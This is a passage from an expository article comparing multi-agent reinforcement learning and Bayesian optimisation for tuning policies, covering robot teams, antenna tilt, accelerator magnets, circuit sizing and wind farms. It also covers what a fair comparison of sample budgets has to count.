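The first step is to assign roles. A network scores how well each agent suits each role in the current state, and a standard algorithm finds the assignment with the highest total score. Suppose robot 1 scores 3 for leading and 2 for steadying, while robot 2 scores 2.5 and 0.5. Robot 1 is the better leader, but robot 2 leads because that assignment has the higher total (2.5 + 2 = 4.5, against 3 + 0.5 = 3.5).

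The second job is to let the roles influence each other. Another network scores every pair of roles and links the pairs with a positive score. Linked roles exchange messages for several rounds and then choose their actions. All pairs share the same networks, so the policy hardly grows with the size of the team. In one task, it has 373 weights for six agents and 393 for fifteen. However, the agents must share their states while they act. A second version drops the roles and messages and gives every agent a copy of one plain network.

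### Which weights interact

Several hundred weights are far too many for an ordinary Gaussian process. The problem becomes easier if the score $v$ is a sum of parts that each depend on only a few weights, because each part can then have its own small Gaussian process. Two weights must belong to the same part if

$$\frac{\partial^2 v}{\partial \theta_a\, \partial \theta_b} \neq 0$$

This second derivative is 0 for $v = \theta_a + \theta_b$ and 1 for $v = \theta_a \theta_b$.

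An episode's score can't be differentiated when the environment is unknown, so Rajpal and colleagues calculate the second derivatives of the policy's outputs, average them over random sets of weights, and keep the pairs of weights with large averages. Each group of weights that all interact with each other gets its own kernel, and the full kernel is the sum of these. The search then tests the policy that maximises the predicted score plus a multiple of the prediction's standard deviation.

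The substitute can miss interactions. Suppose a robot's grip force is $\theta_1 + \theta_2$ and the score is $-(\theta_1 + \theta_2 - 1)^2$. The two parameters don't interact in the force, but they do in the score, because the best value of $\theta_1$ depends on $\theta_2$. Computing limits also restrict the method to about 1,500 interacting pairs, while a policy with 478 weights has 114,003 pairs. Even so, the method beat five other forms of high-dimensional Bayesian optimisation on the harder team tasks, and the others were competitive only on simpler ones.

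### What happened with full and with sparse rewards

The tasks included simulated robots whose limbs belong to different agents, predators chasing faster prey, and drones making deliveries. Each MARL method trained for two million steps, which is about 80,000 chases or 13,000 drone episodes. Rajpal and colleagues used the settings that each method's developers recommend, but they chose the network sizes for their own method through a search that is not counted in the budgets.

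Bayesian optimisation did best where teamwork was hard. SOG, a MARL method whose agents communicate, was strong with few predators, but both versions of DSS-GP-UCB beat it with 15 predators. In the drone task, deliveries earn large rewards but rarely happen by chance, while collisions and empty tanks bring frequent small penalties. Bayesian optimisation found policies that earned high rewards in this task, but the MARL methods did not. The main plots count steps for MARL and policies tested for Bayesian optimisation, which favours Bayesian optimisation, but the conclusions held when both were compared by steps.

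They also tested rewards that arrive only once every several steps. This makes no difference to Bayesian optimisation, which uses only the total reward. The table compares Bayesian optimisation's score with the best of five single-agent reinforcement learners (200,000 steps) and the best of four MARL methods (two million steps).

| Robot | Control | Best learner, reward every step | Best learner, reward every 100 steps | Bayesian optimisation |
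|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | One agent | 2,606 | 679 | 1,147 |
| Hopper | One agent | 2,776 | 988 | 1,009 |
| Swimmer | One agent | 1,950 | 377 | 176 |
| Walker | One agent | 4,297 | 524 | 1,009 |
| Ant | Team | 983 | 565 | 988 |
| Hopper | Team | 639 | 444 | 214 |
| Swimmer | Team | 14 | 14 | 32 |
| Walker | Team | 544 | 444 | 398 |

Reinforcement learning easily beat Bayesian optimisation on all four single-agent robots when rewards came at every step. When rewards came every 100 steps, Bayesian optimisation led on three. In the team versions, the sparse reward lowered most MARL scores but did not change the winner on any robot. Late rewards hurt MARL less than rare ones did. The best method still scored 845 on the team Ant when every reward arrived 100 steps late.

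In this simulator, Ant, Hopper and Walker earn about 1 point per step for staying upright, so standing still for a full 1,000-step episode would score about 1,000. Bayesian optimisation's single-agent scores on those robots are close to that. The high Swimmer scores come from one learner with an added incentive to explore. It scored about 2,000 on all four robots, which is odd for such different tasks, and the other learners reached at most 121 on Swimmer.

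The table also gives the learners' results at the end of training, whereas Bayesian optimisation normally returns the best design it has tested. When Rajpal and colleagues scored the learners by the best policy found during training, the sparse result for the single-agent Walker rose from 524 to 966. The corresponding Hopper result rose to 1,068, higher than Bayesian optimisation's.

### Comparisons in engineering

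Other comparisons that report budgets for both reinforcement learning and Bayesian optimisation seem scarce, especially for wind farms and traffic signals. Most involve a single learner. Dreifuerst, Daulton and colleagues (2020) set the tilt and power of 15 simulated antennas in *Optimizing Coverage and Capacity in Cellular Networks using Machine Learning*. Kaiser, Eichler and colleagues (2023) adjusted five magnets that steer and focus a particle accelerator's beam in *Learning to Do or Learning While Doing*.

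The other two comparisons concern circuit sizing, which means choosing transistor dimensions and other component values so that a circuit meets its specification. *Lighthouse RL* (Gürsoy, Uhlich and colleagues, 2026) sizes two amplifiers for many specifications. *AgenticSizing* (Hao, Verma and colleagues, 2026) sizes four circuits for one specification each, and is the only one of the four comparisons to include MARL.

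| Experiment | One trial | Reinforcement learning | Bayesian optimisation | What the policy could react to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antennas | One setting of every antenna | 300,000 trials | 1,012 trials | Nothing, because the state never changed |
| Magnets | One adjustment of the magnets | Prior training in simulation, then fewer real steps than its rival | No prior training, more real steps | The measured beam and the current settings |
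| Amplifiers, 50 targets | One circuit simulation | 6,000 or 30,000 for training, then up to 30 per target | 150 or 630 per target | The target and the current design |
| Circuits, one target each | One circuit simulation | As many as fit into 2 to 6 hours | The same time | One fixed specification |

The antenna task suits Bayesian optimisation because it needs only fixed settings. The two goals were to leave few places without signal and few with too much interference. Bayesian optimisation used 1,012 evaluations, 512 on settings spread evenly over the allowed range and 500 on settings chosen by the surrogate. Reinforcement learning used 300,000, about 300 times as many, and found trade-offs between the goals that were 1.0% better on average. It needed a separate run for each weighting of the goals, and each run took 30,000 evaluations, about 30 times as many as Bayesian optimisation used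 in total. The 300,000 excludes the runs that Dreifuerst and colleagues used to choose the learner's hyperparameters. They did not continue Bayesian optimisation to see whether it would close the 1% gap.

*Data-driven Optimization and Transfer Learning for Cellular Network Antenna Configurations* (2025) favours Bayesian optimisation partly because a reinforcement learner's random exploration could degrade service on a live network. But Bayesian optimisation also tests poor settings, and Dreifuerst and colleagues point out that neither of their methods is limited to safe ones.

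### Spreading the cost of training

Reusing a policy spreads its training over more networks. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Common Policy for Antenna Tilt Optimization* (2023) describes a policy trained on 21 antennas for 500 simulated episodes of 20 steps, with the layout, antenna heights and traffic changing every episode. After those 10,000 steps, the policy could adjust networks it had not been trained on. Bayesian optimisation used about 1,000 evaluations for one network, so on these figures training a policy would take fewer steps than optimising each network separately once there were more than about ten. This comparison is rough because the tasks differ and the 2023 experiment compared its policy with a rule-based system, not with Bayesian optimisation. *Site-Specific Cell Shaping* (2026) still lists reinforcement learning and Bayesian optimisation as separate lines of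 work on antenna tuning.

Gürsoy and colleagues tested reuse directly. Reinforcement learning needs 6,000 simulations for training and up to 30 more per target, so it uses up to 6,030 for a single target but up to 150 per target when there are 50. They therefore gave Bayesian optimisation 150 simulations per target for the smaller amplifier and 630 for the larger one. The table gives the percentage of targets met, averaged over five runs. The harder targets lie beyond the range used in training.

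| Method | 11 settings | 11 settings, harder targets | 29 settings | 29 settings, harder targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian optimisation | 37.6 | 8.0 | 26.4 | 10.0 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 100 | 50.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Lighthouse RL | 100 | 75.2 | 87.2 | 29.2 |

Lighthouse RL is an ordinary reinforcement learner that starts its training episodes from promising designs it found earlier, instead of always starting from the same design. It beat Bayesian optimisation on the larger amplifier, while the same learner without this change failed completely.

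The comparison is somewhat unfair to Bayesian optimisation, because it started afresh for every target. Each simulation returns the amplifier's gain, bandwidth and stability margins regardless of the target, so a surrogate for those quantities could have reused results from earlier targets. Gürsoy and colleagues did not test this approach.

Wind farms raise the same issue. Turning some turbines slightly away from the wind can raise the whole farm's output, but the best angles change with the wind. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Wind Farm Control* (2026) criticises Bayesian optimisation for treating the farm as a fixed map from settings to power. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning for Wind Farm Control via Expert Demonstrations* (2026) trained one policy for a million steps, after some pretraining, over wind speeds from 8 to 15 metres per second and a 30-degree range of directions.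 The tests covered 28 combinations of speed and direction, which works out to about 36,000 training steps per combination. Bayesian optimisation could run a separate search for each combination, or it could take the wind as an extra input to the surrogate, as the safe tuning method in the previous section did with the round number.

### Equal time for one target

Hao and colleagues gave every method the same number of hours on the same computer and ran each five times. The table shows how many runs met the specification and, in brackets, the average number of simulations in those runs. Evolutionary search repeatedly combines earlier designs and keeps the improvements.

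| Circuit | Settings | Bayesian optimisation | MARL | Evolutionary search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage reference | 26 | 3 (208) | 0 | 5 (936) |
| Two-stage amplifier | 29 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Voltage regulator | 26 | 4 (524) | 1 (542) | 1 (1,131) |
| Regulator with both of the other circuits | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

MARL met the specification in one run out of 20, and Bayesian optimisation in seven. Comparing the methods over equal time should have helped MARL. On the voltage reference, each design took 24 seconds to simulate, and Bayesian optimisation needed another 16 seconds to choose it, while MARL needed only 0.3 seconds. In four hours MARL could therefore simulate about 575 designs and Bayesian optimisation about 355. But 575 simulations are only enough for 14 episodes of 40 steps, which is very little training for a team of neural networks.

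Hao and colleagues propose a team of language-model agents, which did better than all three, with 15 successes and far fewer simulations. The agents can use the model's prior knowledge of circuits and notes from four simpler circuits. However, two of their three successful designs for the largest circuit use more power than the stated limit.

Circuit researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning or Bayesian optimisation needs fewer trials. According to *AnaFlow* (2025), recent studies show that reinforcement learning can be more sample-efficient than Bayesian optimisation, though it still needs hundreds to thousands of simulations for training. Hao and colleagues describe reinforcement learning's sample efficiency as generally low. Both can be right, because a policy that serves 50 targets can need fewer training simulations per target than a policy that serves only one.

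### Training before the real trials begin

The reinforcement learning policy in the accelerator experiment had finished training before the comparison started. It came closer to the target beam than Bayesian optimisation in 96% of 300 simulated tasks, with a median error of 4 micrometres, less than a tenth of Bayesian optimisation's. On the real machine, it did better on 13 of 22 tasks. If the two methods were equally good, one or the other would win at least 13 tasks about half the time, so the real-machine result is weak evidence of an advantage.

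The test on the real accelerator favoured Bayesian optimisation in two ways. It had more steps, and Kaiser and colleagues centred the beam before each measurement session because Bayesian optimisation struggles once the beam leaves the camera's view. The reinforcement learning policy usually brought a lost beam back within a few steps. However, many earlier policies had worked in simulation but sometimes failed completely on the real accelerator, whereas most versions of Bayesian optimisation worked about as well there as in simulation. The step counts don't include the work of fixing those failures.

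### One number or a reward at every step

Suppose a crate lift lasts 100 steps and robot 2 slips at step 60. A reinforcement learner receives 100 rewards, including the drop at step 60. Bayesian optimisation receives only their total, which could be just as low if the grip had been poor from the start.

Reinforcement learning loses this advantage if intermediate rewards are uninformative or misleading. A learner that gets one reward every 100 steps has to work out which of 100 joint actions earned it. In the drone task, frequent penalties can teach drones to stick to short, safe deliveries. Bayesian optimisation is less easily misled because it compares whole episodes, but its policy must have few enough parameters for a surrogate to model.

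### What a fair comparison has to count

Tuning can use more environment steps than the final training run. *Rethinking Ratio-Based Trust Regions for Policy Optimization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allowed 40 tuning trials for MAPPO and 80 for methods with more settings to tune, with up to five training runs per trial. Tuning MAPPO could therefore take 200 runs, or 400 million steps if each run lasted two million. Stopping weak trials early reduces this total.

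Bayesian optimisation also has settings to tune. Kaiser and colleagues found that versions which favoured quick improvement did well in simulation but failed on the accelerator. A fair comparison would count the trials spent tuning both methods and separate simulated trials from real ones. It would also score both methods by the same rule, either the final result or the best one found, and state how many tasks the trained policy will be used for. Results after different numbers of trials would help show whether the slower method eventually overtakes the faster one.

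### Combining the two

Engineers can use Bayesian optimisation to tune a reinforcement learner, as in the trust-region paper. It suits this task because there are only a few settings, such as the learning rate, and each evaluation is a training run that takes a lot of computation and ends in one number. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) used Bayesian optimisation to choose the settings for robots that learn to avoid blocking each other, but additional samples brought no further improvement.

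Bayesian optimisation can also find a good starting point for reinforcement learning. Gürsoy and colleagues tested RoSeOpt, an earlier method that does this for circuits. On the smaller amplifier it met 58.2% of the normal targets, and 87.2% when allowed finer adjustments. On the larger amplifier the original version averaged 13.2% with a standard deviation of 26.4, which is consistent with one run meeting 66% of the targets and four meeting none. Gürsoy and colleagues attribute the variation to the starting designs. *DNN-Opt* (2021) combines the two methods more closely, in a neural-network search that avoids the heavy computation Gaussian processes require.

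Reinforcement learning can help Bayesian optimisation in turn. *None To Optima in Few Shots* (2025) uses earlier tasks to train agents to search. An agent's state is the last few designs and their scores, its action is the next design to test, and its reward rises as the best score so far approaches the optimum. A network trained on the recorded searches then supplies the prior for a new task, so Bayesian optimisation starts with some information about how good searches tend to go. An engineer with records of similar designs could save expensive trials this way, though the prior may mislead the search if the new task is very different.
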